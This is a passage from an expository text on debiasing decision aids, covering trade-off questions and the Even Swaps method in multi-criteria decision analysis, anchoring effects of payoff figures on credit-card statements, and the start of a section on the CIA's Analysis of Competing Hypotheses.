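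They recommend no particular remedy for framing or order. Cherkasky's team complained two years later that the standards still did not address the biases that readers bring to an aid. Abhyankar and colleagues did offer some evidence on layout. In six studies of aids that set the options side by side, between 71 and 96 percent of users called the aid balanced. In four studies of aids that had no such display, or whose layout was unclear, between 16 and 57 percent did. The aids differed in many other ways, so the layout may not explain the difference in ratings.

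All of these studies measured balance by asking users. This can catch an aid that openly favors one treatment, but it is a poor test for order effects. A woman who read about tamoxifen's benefits last can't know that she would have liked the drug less if she had read about them first, so she may call the aid balanced. To detect order effects, researchers have to give different women versions in different orders and compare what they think, as Ubel's team did. That takes hundreds of participants who face the decision, and a small clinic writing its own leaflet is unlikely to find them.

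## Choice software: correcting for the reference point

Software that asks questions can detect a bias in a single user by asking about the same preference from two starting points and comparing the answers. A clinic needs hundreds of readers to find out whether its leaflet sways them, because each reader sees only one version. Programs that help people choose among flats, offices or suppliers already ask many questions about preferences. Researchers have worked out how some of these questions distort the answers, and how a program might order or pair them so that the distortions cancel.

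### Scores, weights and trade-off questions

The general name for this kind of tool is multi-criteria decision analysis. Its simplest form is the weighted sum that DCIDA uses for patients. Each option gets a score s on each attribute, from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. Each attribute gets a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The value of an option with n attributes is

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

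A weight measures how much it matters to go from the worst level of an attribute to the best, so it depends on the options in the list. If every flat costs between 790 and 810 euros a month, rent should get almost no weight, even from someone who is short of money. A slider marked "importance of rent" doesn't make this clear, and users may set it by how much they worry about money in general. A trade-off question avoids the problem by naming the actual amounts.

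Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, put tradeoff questions to people who imagined choosing a flat. Rents ran from 600 to 1,500 euros, commutes from 5 to 15 kilometres, and distances to the shops from 100 to 500 metres. Participant 64 cared most about rent and least about the shops. This participant said that a flat with the longest commute would need a rent of 1,000 euros to be as good as one with the shortest commute and the highest rent. The participant's answers about how good different rents were give 1,000 euros a score of about 0.42, so the weight of commuting is 0.42 times the weight of rent. A similar question about the shops gave 1,200 euros, which scores 0.25. Since the weights add up to 1, they come to 0.60 for rent, 0.25 for the commute and 0.15 for the shops. With n attributes, n − 1 tradeoff answers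 are enough to set the weights.

### The same flat from two starting points

Answering a trade-off question often means giving up one thing to get another, and a loss-averse person gives too much weight to what they give up. Suppose one square metre is truly worth 10 euros of monthly rent to a tenant who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

A tenant lives in a flat of 30 square metres, and a program asks how much more rent they would pay for 10 extra square metres. The extra space is a gain worth 100 euros to them. The extra rent is a loss, and they weigh each euro lost twice as heavily, so they will pay only 50 euros more. Their answer implies that a square metre is worth 5 euros.

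The same tenant now has a flat of 40 square metres and is asked what rent reduction would make up for losing 10 of them. Losing the space feels like losing 200 euros, while the lower rent is a gain and counts at face value. The tenant therefore wants 200 euros off, which implies a value of 20 euros per square metre.

Either answer alone is wrong by a factor of two, and the designer could not tell this from the answer itself. A program that has both can take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The square root of 5 × 20 is 10, the true rate, whereas the ordinary average, 12.5, is too high. The geometric mean works because loss aversion divides one answer by 2 and multiplies the other by 2, so the 2s cancel in the product. Any other factor would cancel too, including a factor below 1 for the minority of people who weigh gains more heavily than losses. An analyst correcting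 a single answer would have to know how loss averse this particular tenant was.

The errors cancel exactly only if the tenant exaggerates losses of space and money equally. Suppose that losing money counts 1.5 times as much as gaining it, and losing space counts three times as much as gaining it. The answers are then 6.7 and 30 euros per square metre, and their geometric mean is about 14. This is closer than 30 to the true value of 10, but still only a rough guide.

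Transport economists have the same difficulty with travel time, because people want more money for a slower trip than they will pay for a faster one. De Borger and Fosgerau (2007), in *Discrete Choices and the Trade-Off Between Money and Time*, built a model that recovers a "reference-free" value of time from such choices. Besides the two usual measures, they use an equivalent gain and an equivalent loss, in which the person compares two improvements or two deteriorations. This suggests that one question could be enough for the tenant in the invented example. Asked which rent cut would be as welcome as 10 extra square metres, the tenant would say 100 euros, because both are gains and neither counts double. This works only if the tenant sees both as gains, and a tenant who has already started to think of the larger flat as theirs may not.

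Asking each trade-off question from both sides is safer, but it doubles the number of questions. For six attributes, a program needs ten instead of five.

### A test with 336 people

Sun and colleagues tested a related correction, for anchoring. In the usual procedure, people adjust their most important attribute, starting from its worst level. The team suspected that people don't adjust it far enough, which would make the other attribute look less valuable than it is. So they also asked the questions from the other end, with the least important attribute as the standard. Participant 64 was now asked how short the commute would need to be to match having the shops at 100 metres instead of 500, and answered 10 kilometres. By this participant's scores, commuting then deserves twice the weight of the shops, and rent four times. The weights become 0.57 for rent, 0.29 for commuting and 0.14 for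 the shops.

The participant gave rent 2.4 times the weight of commuting when asked directly, but the answers about the shops implied a ratio of 2. This inconsistency can change the choice. Suppose one flat scores 0.7 on rent and 0 on everything else, and another scores 0 on rent and 1 on everything else. With the first set of weights, the cheaper flat scores higher, 0.42 to 0.40. With the second, it scores lower, 0.40 to 0.43.

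The same pattern appeared across the 336 participants. The attribute each person ranked in the middle got an average weight of 0.27 in the usual procedure and 0.33 when the procedure started from the other end. When the team used each person's weights to rank five simulated flats, the two procedures put about 15 percent of pairs in opposite orders. A combined method, which finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers, gave the middle attribute 0.30. Its rankings disagreed with those of the two procedures on 10 and 7 percent of pairs.

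Sun and colleagues conclude that the combined method reduces the bias. That is plausible, since their derivation shows that too little adjustment should push the two sets of weights in opposite directions, as happened. But a method that fits both sets of answers would almost inevitably produce weights between the two, and nobody knows the participants' true weights. The experiment provides stronger evidence that asking from one end alone is risky.

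For n attributes the combined method needs 2n − 3 questions. With six attributes that makes nine, because the two sets of five questions share the comparison of the most and the least important attribute. Comparing every attribute with every other would take 15. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the benefit persists with more attributes, when the questions become tiring. Their participants had only three attributes and still found the task hard. Of the 440 people recruited, 36 did not finish, and 68 gave answers outside the permitted range or the same answer to every question about scores. Nearly a quarter of the sample was therefore unusable, although about two-thirds of those who remained had a bachelor's or master's degree.

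### How errors build up along a path

Some tools don't use weights. In the Even Swaps method, which John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in the late 1990s, the user rewrites an option by changing two attributes so that it stays equally attractive, for instance by pairing a shorter commute with a higher rent. The user repeats this until the options are the same on one attribute, which then no longer matters, and moves on to the next. The user eliminates an option when another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, and chooses the last option left.

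The order of the swaps matters in practice, though in theory it should not. Suppose the invented tenant is now choosing between two flats and values a minute of commuting at 3 euros of monthly rent. The small flat has 30 square metres, a commute of 30 minutes and a rent of 700 euros. The large one has 40 square metres, a commute of 50 minutes and a rent of 800 euros. The extra space is worth 100 euros a month to the tenant, but the longer commute offsets 60 euros of that and the rent is 100 euros higher, so the large flat is worse by 60 euros a month.

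Suppose the tenant rewrites the large flat to match the small one. They want 200 euros off for giving up 10 square metres, which brings the rent to 600. They should pay 60 euros for a commute that is 20 minutes shorter but will pay only 30, which brings the rent to 630. The flats now differ only in rent, and the tenant wrongly chooses the large one. Both errors favored the large flat, because its rent fell too far in the first swap and rose too little in the second.

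If the tenant rewrites the small flat instead, its rent goes up by 50 euros for the space and down by 120 for the commute. It ends at 630 euros against 800 for the other flat, and wins by 170. Whichever flat the tenant rewrites gets an unfair advantage, and every further attribute adds to it.

Real people behave like this too. In *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) had participants follow different sequences of swaps, which systematically led to different choices. They attribute this to the build-up of two biases, loss aversion and scale compatibility. Scale compatibility, also known as measuring-stick bias, means that people give extra weight to the attribute in which they state their answer. If the tenant gives rent 1.5 times its proper weight because the answers are in euros, 10 square metres will be worth 67 euros instead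 of 100. The actual difference between the two rents is still 100 euros, so it counts for too much and favours the cheaper flat.

Jenytin (2016), in *Simulaatiotutkimus kognitiivisten vinoumien vaikutuksesta Even Swaps –menetelmässä*, a plan for a simulation study at Aalto University in Finland, puts both biases into a pair of formulas. In the terms of the flat example, where r is the true worth of a square metre in euros, L the extra weight of a loss, S the extra weight of the measuring stick and e a random error, they are:

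euros wanted per square metre given up = r × L × e / S

euros paid per square metre gained = r × e / (L × S)

Multiplying the two answers cancels L but not S, so asking the tenant from both starting points does not correct measuring-stick bias. With S at 1.5, the geometric mean of the two answers is 6.7 euros instead of 10.

### Making the errors cancel

*On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases* (Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, 2020) proposes four ways to arrange the questions so that such errors offset one another. Users don't have to try to be less biased, and the analyst doesn't change their answers.

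One technique counters loss aversion by adding a hypothetical middle option as the reference point. For the tenant this would be a flat of 35 square metres with a 40-minute commute. The tenant changes both real flats on paper to match it, adjusting the rents to compensate. The small flat's rent goes up by 25 euros and down by 60, to 665. The large flat's goes down by 100 and up by 15, to 715. The adjusted rents are too low by 55 and 65 euros respectively, so the errors nearly cancel.

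Rotating the reference point also counters loss aversion. The tenant might match the flats on size by rewriting the large one, and on commute by rewriting the small one, so that each flat benefits from one error. The table shows the results, starting with what the tenant would do without bias.

| How the tenant matches the flats | Final rent, small flat | Final rent, large flat | Choice | Swaps |
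|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, large flat rewritten | 700 | 760 | Small, by 60 | 2 |
| Large flat rewritten | 700 | 630 | Large, by 70 | 2 |
| Small flat rewritten | 630 | 800 | Small, by 170 | 2 |
| Both rewritten to match a middle flat | 665 | 715 | Small, by 50 | 4 |
| Rotation | 580 | 600 | Small, by 20 | 2 |

Rotation needs no extra swaps here, but it comes closer to producing the wrong choice because the errors on size and commute are unequal. Using the middle flat as the reference is more accurate but takes twice as many swaps. That ratio falls as the list grows. If no option drops out early, comparing five flats on five attributes takes 16 swaps with one of the flats as the reference and 20 with a hypothetical flat.

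Lahtinen and colleagues suggest countering measuring-stick bias by stating every answer in an attribute on which the options do not differ. In their example, three flats differ in rent, size and condition, but all have a 60-minute commute. The user values everything in minutes of commuting. If minutes get too much weight, the values of all other attributes shrink in the same proportion, so the ranking of the flats stays the same. This method requires an extra round of swaps, because the user must match the rents as well. Many people may also find it odd to say how many minutes a better kitchen is worth.

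The remaining technique is to restart after a few options have dropped out. The user discards the rewritten versions of the others and begins again from the original facts, which removes the accumulated errors. Restarting also helps with tools that use weights, because people tend to adjust a weight too little when the range of an attribute changes. With the weakest options gone, the ranges are narrower and the weights matter less.

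A single extra question can sometimes correct the bias. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path Dependence in Operational Research*, describe a user who finds three attributes equally important but doubles the weight of whichever one serves as the measuring stick in a comparison. If the user compares the first attribute with the second, then the second with the third, using the first and then the second as the measuring stick, the weights come out as 4 : 2 : 1. Adding a comparison of the third with the first, with the third as the measuring stick, gives each attribute the advantage once, and the best-fitting weights become 1 : 1 : 1. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen warn that this is possible only if the designer understands well how the bias works. If the added question had favored the first attribute again, it would have corrected the weights only in part, to about 2.5 : 1.6 : 1.

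Instruction alone may also correct for loss aversion. In *Path Dependency in the Even Swaps Method*, a master's thesis at Aalto, people thought about each trade-off from two reference points before answering, and the effect of loss aversion could no longer be found. This takes some thought but no additional answers. Instructions meant to reduce measuring-stick bias had no such effect, which supports Arkes's view that each kind of error needs its own remedy. A program probably has to deal with measuring-stick bias through its choice of questions.

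### Results with simulated users

Most of the evidence that the techniques improve choices comes from computer simulations. In Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin's *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, an earlier presentation of their work, simulated users worked through Even Swaps with two to eight options and three to eight attributes. The users gave the measuring stick 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5 times its proper weight, and losses 1, 1.2 or 1.4 times their proper weight. In half the settings they also made random errors. The researchers counted how often each method led to the option an unbiased user would have chosen.

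| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One real option as a fixed reference | 86% |
| Hypothetical middle option | 92% |
| Middle option and neutral measuring stick | 94% |
| Pairs of options, neutral stick, rotation, restarting | 93% |
| Pairs of options, neutral stick, middle option, restarting | 98% |

The method that scored 98 percent takes about twice as many swaps as the others. In the simulation, it was always right when users made no random errors. The middle option alone removes nearly half of the mistakes and takes a few more swaps, so it looks like the better choice for an ordinary decision. But it does not correct for measuring-stick bias, and its results got worse as that bias grew.

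Jenytin's finished study, *Simulaatiotutkimus kognitiivisten vinoumien vaikutuksen vähentämisestä Even Swaps –menetelmässä* (2016), supports the same conclusion. A technique proposed by Lahtinen and Hämäläinen did best in 72 percent of the simulated situations. Using a middle option beat the standard method in 76 percent of them. The standard method fell further behind as problems got larger, because the other techniques have more chances to average out errors over a longer series of swaps.

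These figures need some caution. The simulated users have exactly the biases that the techniques are meant to cancel, and no others. Jenytin warns against fitting new techniques too closely to these two biases. On the other hand, the users' loss aversion goes no higher than 1.4, well below the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, so the standard method may do worse with some real people than it did here. The simulated users also never tire. They answer the fortieth question as carefully as the first, which matters most for the method that asks the most questions.

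### Real decisions

Lahtinen and colleagues say that they cannot use real decision makers to compare whole methods, and that even with students, going through all the techniques repeatedly is very cumbersome. They also found very little work on reducing bias in practice, although a 2015 review of biases in decision analysis drew on 175 references. Maule and Maule (2016), in *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*, describe a more basic obstacle, which is that an organization using decision analysis is usually making a decision that will not come up again, so there is no similar unaided decision to compare it with. Nor can anyone look up a person's true values to check whether a tool found them. The invented tenant's true rate is 10 euros by assumption. A real tenant who answers 5 and then 20 may have no settled rate, in which case 10 is a reasonable compromise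 that the tenant never stated.

Many people who are supposed to use such methods avoid them. Engineering guidelines call for formal comparisons of this kind, but Smith, Piatelli-Palmarini and Bahill, in *Cognitive Biases Affect the Acceptance of Tradeoff Studies*, quote a 1999 tutorial reporting that Bahill had asked several large aerospace companies for examples and had not yet found one. The possible reasons they list include that the methods seem complicated and that different methods have recommended different options. Debiasing could make the first problem worse, because it adds questions that seem to repeat earlier ones. It might ease the second if it makes the result depend less on the path, but a user who sees both the 5 and the 20 may conclude that the program is unreliable.

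Software can save some of the effort. *Observations from computer-supported Even Swaps experiments using the Smart-Swaps software* (Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Lievonen, 2005) describes a web program that guides users through the swaps. *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier* (Mustajoki and Hämäläinen, 2005) adds a running model of the user's preferences, which helps to identify options that are practically beaten by another and can be dropped early. Later work on the program also looked for the shortest sequence of swaps, but that sequence may well be one that always rewrites the same options, which is how loss aversion builds up. Jenytin therefore suggests that such software should look for the shortest sequence in which the biases still average out, and that researchers should find out whether real users can manage its questions.

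## Calculators for savings and credit-card debt

It is hard to show that choice software has corrected a tenant's answer, because nobody can look up what a square metre is truly worth to that tenant. Debt is easier to study because the balance, interest rate and monthly payment determine when it will be paid off, and researchers can compare people's guesses with that date. Most people guess too early. Many pension companies now send savers the results of such calculations, and US law requires card lenders to print them on statements. Some of the printed figures have led people to make worse choices.

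### Treating compound growth as a straight line

Savings and unpaid debts grow by more each year because interest earns further interest, but people tend to expect them to grow by the same amount each year. This error is called exponential-growth bias, and Soll and colleagues name it as one reason people delay saving for retirement.

People make a similar mistake about debts they are paying off. Suppose someone owes 5,000 dollars on a card that charges 1.5 percent a month, buys nothing more with it and pays 100 dollars a month. Dividing 5,000 by 100 gives an estimate of 50 months. But the first month's interest is 75 dollars, so the first payment reduces the debt by only 25 dollars, and the second reduces it by 25.37. After 50 months the cardholder still owes 3,158 dollars. The cardholder finishes paying in month 94, having paid 4,311 dollars in interest.

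For a balance B, a monthly interest rate r and a monthly payment p, the number of months is

n = −ln(1 − rB/p) / ln(1 + r)

and the payment that clears the debt in n months is

p = rB / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The fraction rB/p, here 0.75, is the share of the first payment that goes to interest. As it approaches 1, the number of months rises steeply, so small changes in a low payment have a large effect on the repayment time.

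| Monthly payment | Months by simple division | Actual months | Total interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 dollars | 67 | never ends | no limit |
| 80 dollars | 63 | 187 | 9,898 dollars |
| 100 dollars | 50 | 94 | 4,311 dollars |
| 139 dollars | 36 | 53 | 2,241 dollars |
| 181 dollars | 28 | 36 | 1,505 dollars |

Someone who owes 5,000 dollars at 18 percent annual interest and wants to be out of debt in three years may divide 5,000 by 36 and pay 139 dollars a month. Because this ignores interest, repayment will take nearly a year and a half longer than planned. A more careful person paying 100 dollars a month may notice that the first payment reduces the debt by only 25 dollars, and divide 5,000 by 25 to get 200 months. That estimate is too long, because interest falls as the debt shrinks and each payment reduces the debt by more than the last.

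Minimum payments make the problem harder because they shrink as the balance falls. In Britain the minimum is typically the month's interest and fees plus 1 percent of the balance, or 5 pounds if that is more. The balance therefore falls by about 1 percent a month, so half of it remains after 69 months. Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?*, asked British cardholders how long it would take to clear about 1,030 pounds at 18.9 percent a year by paying only the minimum. The answer is 18 years and 9 months. Of the 583 people who had received no help, 96 percent guessed too low, and 38 percent expected to finish within three years. Only 2.9 percent of the people invited took the survey, but the researchers expected those who did to be more financially sophisticated than average.

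Soll and colleagues suggest teaching people the rule of 72. Dividing 72 by the annual interest rate gives roughly how many years money takes to double. At 5 percent that is 14.4 years, close to the true 14.2, whereas assuming straight-line growth gives 20. The rule is free and easy to remember, but it doesn't cover a debt with monthly payments, which requires a calculator.

### Projections of retirement income

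The longer people save, the more the bias makes them underestimate their final balance. Suppose two people save 100 dollars a month until they are 65 and earn 5 percent a year. The one who starts at 45 ends up with about 41,100 dollars, and the one who starts at 25 with about 152,600. Someone who counts interest on each deposit but forgets interest on that interest would predict 36,000 and 95,900. The prediction is 13 percent too low for the late starter and 37 percent too low for the early one, who has more to gain from an accurate figure.

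One remedy is to show employees graphs of how their wealth would grow at different rates of saving. Another is to give them the result as retirement income, which is easier to compare with a salary than a lump sum is. Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2014), in *What will my account really be worth?*, tested this in a field experiment with nearly 17,000 employees of the University of Minnesota, who could contribute to a voluntary retirement plan on top of the university's own. The researchers sent out age-specific projections of the extra retirement income that additional contributions would bring, along with information on how to enroll.

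Goda and colleagues concluded that this kind of mailing can modestly increase saving at a low cost per person. The university's staff were better educated than the national population and had more retirement savings, since they had both Social Security and a generous employer plan. Many may not have needed to save more, so the effect could be different among people with less saved. Sending projections and enrollment information together was sensible, because some people misjudge how savings grow and others never get round to filling in the form.

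An increase in saving is an imperfect measure of whether a projection has corrected the bias. Suppose the 25-year-old wants 100,000 dollars at 65. A saver who expects straight-line growth would think this takes 104 dollars a month, but it takes 66. After learning this, a saver with a fixed goal could reasonably save less.

Projections also depend on a guess about investment returns. The early starter's 152,600 dollars falls to 92,600 if the return is 3 percent and rises to 262,500 if it is 7 percent. A statement that prints only one of these figures makes the projection look far more certain than it is. Printing all three is more accurate, but the reader then has to decide which to plan for.

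### The three-year figure on card statements

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 requires statements to show how long it would take to clear the balance by paying only the minimum, and the total cost of doing so. If that would take more than three years, the statement must also show the monthly payment that clears the balance in 36 months. One real statement with a balance of 2,062 dollars showed that paying 25 dollars a month would take 11 years and cost 3,723 dollars in all, while paying 71 dollars a month would take three years and cost 2,548 dollars. For the 5,000-dollar debt, the 36-month payment shown would be 181 dollars.

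A credit-card statement that shows the monthly payment needed to clear the balance in three years saves the cardholder a calculation that most people get wrong. But the printed amount is easy to copy, which is a mistake for anyone who would have paid more. In *Dual payoff scenario warnings on credit card statements elicit suboptimal payoff decisions*, Hershfield and Roese (2014) asked people recruited online to imagine a balance of 2,663 dollars with a minimum payment of 53. Those who saw only these two figures said they would pay 1,063 dollars on average. When people also saw that 90 dollars a month would clear the debt in three years, the average fell to 429 dollars, and 79 percent chose exactly 90. The share who would pay the whole balance fell from 32 to 13 percent.

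Hershfield and Roese then varied the three-year payment printed for a balance of 1,988 dollars, showing 51 dollars to one group and 66 to another. About 68 percent of each group chose the amount they saw. In another experiment, they asked what payment would be appropriate. People who had seen the three-year figure gave an average of 178 dollars, against 470 for people who had seen only the balance and the minimum. Respondents seem to have read the figure as a recommendation. They had some reason to think it was meaningful, unlike the random numbers in classic anchoring experiments.

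The drop in payments depends on the suggested payment being low. When the balance was 200 dollars and the suggested payment was 80, the average payment did not fall significantly, though the share of people paying in full still dropped from 53 to 21 percent. The marketing researcher Linda Salisbury found a similar pattern in 2014. According to Sussman's (2016) summary of her results, the suggested payment led more people to pay that amount and fewer to pay more, and the overall effect was negative.

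A feature meant to correct one bias had therefore created a new anchor. The harm depends on what people would have paid otherwise, as the example of the 5,000-dollar debt shows. The example assumes that each cardholder keeps their monthly payment fixed until the debt is gone.

| Payment without the figure | Payment with the figure | Change in total interest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars a month | 181 dollars a month | 2,806 dollars less |
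| 250 dollars a month | 181 dollars a month | 516 dollars more |
| The whole balance at once | 181 dollars a month | 1,505 dollars more |

When one person raises their payment from 100 dollars, the interest saved offsets the extra interest of five people who lower theirs from 250, but not that of two people who would otherwise have paid the full balance at once. The average payment in an experiment doesn't show this because it gives the most weight to people who pay large amounts, while misjudging compound interest costs the most for people who pay just above the minimum.

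### What American cardholders paid

People can easily say they would pay 2,000 dollars when the payment is hypothetical. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) instead used data from 160 million real card accounts. The 2009 CARD Act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, so the team compared how the two kinds of account changed over the same period. The difference is the effect of the law if both would otherwise have followed the same trend.

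The effect was small. In a 2013 draft, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the share of account holders paying the 36-month amount rose by 0.5 percentage points, from a base of 5.7 percent. By 2014 they had found no evidence that overall payments changed. Adams and colleagues, who reviewed this and a later study, estimated that the gain was at most 57 to 62 million dollars a year and noted that it might be zero. US consumers owed about 850 billion dollars on their cards at the time. The same law's limits on fees, which didn't require consumers to read anything, saved them an estimated 11.9 billion dollars a year.

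The debiasing feature helped little, though the new anchor did far less harm than the experiments suggested. Part of the reason may be that people don't look at the feature. When Hershfield and Roese surveyed American adults in 2013, 31 percent said they saw their card statement only on a website, and the law's format was designed for paper. Some people may also have raised their payments while others lowered them, leaving the total about the same.

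### Three dates instead of one

Britain had no such requirement, so its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, could test alternatives first. Adams and colleagues report trials covering 183,441 cardholders between 2016 and 2018. A large colored graphic showed how long the debt would last at the minimum payment, and what monthly payments would clear it in one, two and three years. With three figures, no single one looks like the recommended amount. The designers also left out the size of the minimum payment in pounds, in case people anchored on it. They openly advised cardholders to pay faster and explained how to set up a fixed automatic payment.

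In the first trial, the lender put the graphic on the monthly statements of some of its 29,683 participating cardholders. After six statements, their debt, payments and borrowing costs were nearly the same as those of cardholders who got ordinary statements. The trial was large enough to rule out any economically meaningful effect.

The second trial involved 153,758 cards whose holders paid the minimum automatically each month. Some holders received a separate letter or email with figures for their own balance, and a control group received nothing. The message led 1 to 2 percent of recipients to switch away from the automatic minimum, most of them to a fixed payment. Across two of the three lenders, debt fell by as much as 2 percent after four months, but the fall didn't last. A few people had made a one-off payment earlier than they otherwise would have. After nine statements, the only sign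 of a lasting reduction came from one version with a reminder at one lender, and the same version didn't produce one at another lender.

People who had received a letter later guessed on average that the 1,030-pound debt would last 85 months, compared with 71 months among those who had not. The right answer is 225 months, and 93 percent still guessed too low. The graphic avoided the single anchor, but it reduced the underlying bias only slightly and left behavior almost unchanged.

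### Hiding the lowest option

The regulator also tested a stronger change that needed no explanation of interest. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *The semblance of success in nudging consumers*, studied 40,708 people who were setting up automatic payments on a new card. Some saw the usual choice of the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance, while others saw the same page without the minimum. The designers avoided suggesting a fixed amount because the American research had shown that people would copy it.

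About 37 percent of people shown the usual options chose to pay the minimum automatically, compared with 10 percent of those not shown that option. A second lender was so concerned by a similar shift that it left the trial after a week. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues would have expected debt to fall by about 4.5 percent if nothing else had changed. The table shows the results after seven statements, or about six months.

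| Outcome | Usual choice | Change with the minimum hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment of the minimum | 35.5% | −21.7 points |
| Automatic payment of a fixed amount | 29.6% | +16.7 points |
| No automatic payment | 21.9% | +4.4 points |
| Paid exactly the minimum that month | 30.1% | −7.1 points |
| Missed a payment that month | 3.7% | +0.4 points |
| Debt after the month's payment | 1,963 pounds | +4 pounds |

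The margin of error on the last figure runs from 30 pounds less to 38 pounds more. Many people had chosen fixed amounts barely above the minimum payment, and as their balances grew over the first months, the minimum rose to match those amounts. People with higher automatic payments made smaller payments by hand. Others gave up on automatic payment altogether, and more of them missed a payment and risked a late fee.

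The most likely reason is that the cardholders had no spare money. The team could see the bank balances of 3,753 of them. In the 90 days before they opened the card, half of these balances had at some point fallen to practically nothing, and 84 percent had fallen to 500 pounds or less. In Arkes's terms, the designers had matched their remedy to a guessed cause, the pull of a low number, but for these people the cause seems to have been something else.

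### Designs without a suggested amount

Hershfield and Roese's remedy is a single added sentence. In their final experiment, the balance was $1,988 and the three-year payment was $51. They added different lines after the three-year figure and compared the payments people said they would make.

| What the statement showed | Average payment | Would pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and minimum only | 720 dollars | 28% |
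| Three-year figure | 196 dollars | 7% |
| Three-year figure and a reminder to think of one's budget | 225 dollars | 8% |
| Three-year figure and the full balance again | 318 dollars | 12% |
| Three-year figure and "You can pay any amount between $0 and $1988" | 890 dollars | 37% |

The last line takes a few seconds to read and seems to cancel the anchor completely. But the evidence for adding it to statements comes from hypothetical payments, which later work shows can be badly misleading. In one online experiment in Britain, hiding the minimum raised the amount people said they would pay by 12.4 percent of the balance. *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) reports a test of the same change with 6,714 real cardholders in a US lender's payment app, starting in March 2025. After six statements, it had not raised payments.

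The usual version of the app let people pay the minimum, half the statement balance, the whole balance or any amount they typed. Other versions left out the minimum, or both the minimum and the half-balance option. Hiding the minimum reduced the share of people who paid exactly that amount by about 4 percentage points, but many just paid up to a dollar more. The share who first tried to pay less than the minimum rose from 34 percent in the usual version to about 53 percent when the app hid the minimum and 64 percent when it hid both options. A warning then showed these people the minimum, and they raised their payment to meet it.

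Guttman-Kenney argues that people treat the minimum as a target and stretch to reach it, which explains why so many payments fall exactly on it or just above it and so few just below. If so, the minimum raises payments, at least for people short of cash, whereas earlier researchers thought it lowered them. The cards in this trial had an average limit of only about 290 dollars, and better-off customers might respond differently. But he found no effect even among those who seemed able to borrow more. The shorter menu was a small burden on everyone who saw it, since they had to make 0.4 to 0.85 more payment choices each month, on top of the usual 3.8.

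Listing more payment amounts is no safer. In experiments by Salisbury and Min Zhao, described in the American Marketing Association's *Do Minimum Payment Warnings Help Consumers?*, more people said they would pay in full when they chose from a list than when they filled in a blank. But in the app, the option to pay half attracted people who would otherwise have paid slightly less and, for the first few months, some who would otherwise have paid in full. Even a suggested payment far above the three-year figure can lead some people to pay less than they otherwise would.

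A calculator could avoid suggesting an amount by having users first enter the date they want to be out of debt. Someone who owes 5,000 dollars and chooses a date two years away would see that this takes 250 dollars a month, and could try a later date if that is too much. None of these trials tested such a design. It would take users longer than copying a printed figure, and a date filled in as an example could easily become an anchor itself. It would also be most useful to people who have the money but misjudge the interest, and the bank records suggest that they are a minority of those who carry card debt.

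## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts have to judge which of several explanations is most likely, using reports that may be incomplete, mistaken or planted by an adversary. In the 1970s Richards Heuer, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), developed a decision aid for this task called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which consists of little more than a table.

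The table targets confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes how most analysts work. They pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the information supports it, and stop looking if it does. But the same information often fits other answers. For example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

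In Arkes's scheme this looks mostly like an error of association, since the favored answer brings supporting evidence to mind. The table prompts other associations by giving each rival explanation its own column.

### The steps

The analyst starts by listing all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. Heuer thought more than seven would be hard to manage. The analyst then lists the evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see, such as an army's preparations to attack.

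The analyst then draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and fills it in row by row, marking each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help to choose between them and can be removed. After completing the rows, the analyst reads down the columns. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, reports the likelihood of all the hypotheses, and names future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

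Supporting evidence hardly counts in ranking the hypotheses. Heuer reasoned that anyone can list many facts consistent with almost any sensible hypothesis, while one solid contrary fact may be enough to reject it.

### Iraq

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts judged that the country had weapons of mass destruction, but it turned out to have none. A commission reported to the president in 2005 that in several instances analysts had "accepted information that fit the prevailing theory and rejected information that contradicted it" (quoted in *Debiasing Decisions*). This closely matches the error Heuer had in mind.

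That failure and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to reforms. In 2004 Congress passed a law that required agencies to use structured analytic techniques, the agencies' name for step-by-step methods like Heuer's, and the techniques became a standard part of analysts' training. Britain made similar changes. A 2009 US government manual called Heuer's method highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence.

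### Counting marks and Bayes' rule

Suppose a closed chemical plant has reopened in a country that an agency watches. It may be making pesticides or nerve agents, or the government may be bluffing to frighten a neighbor. The invented figures below show the chance of seeing each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. The analyst marks evidence as inconsistent (I) with a hypothesis when that chance is below one half.

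| Evidence | Pesticides | Nerve agents | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant buys phosphorus compounds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 (I) |
| Soldiers guard the gate | 0.4 (I) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The owner turns away foreign buyers | 0.4 (I) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The buildings have no air filters | 0.9 | 0.05 (I) | 0.9 |
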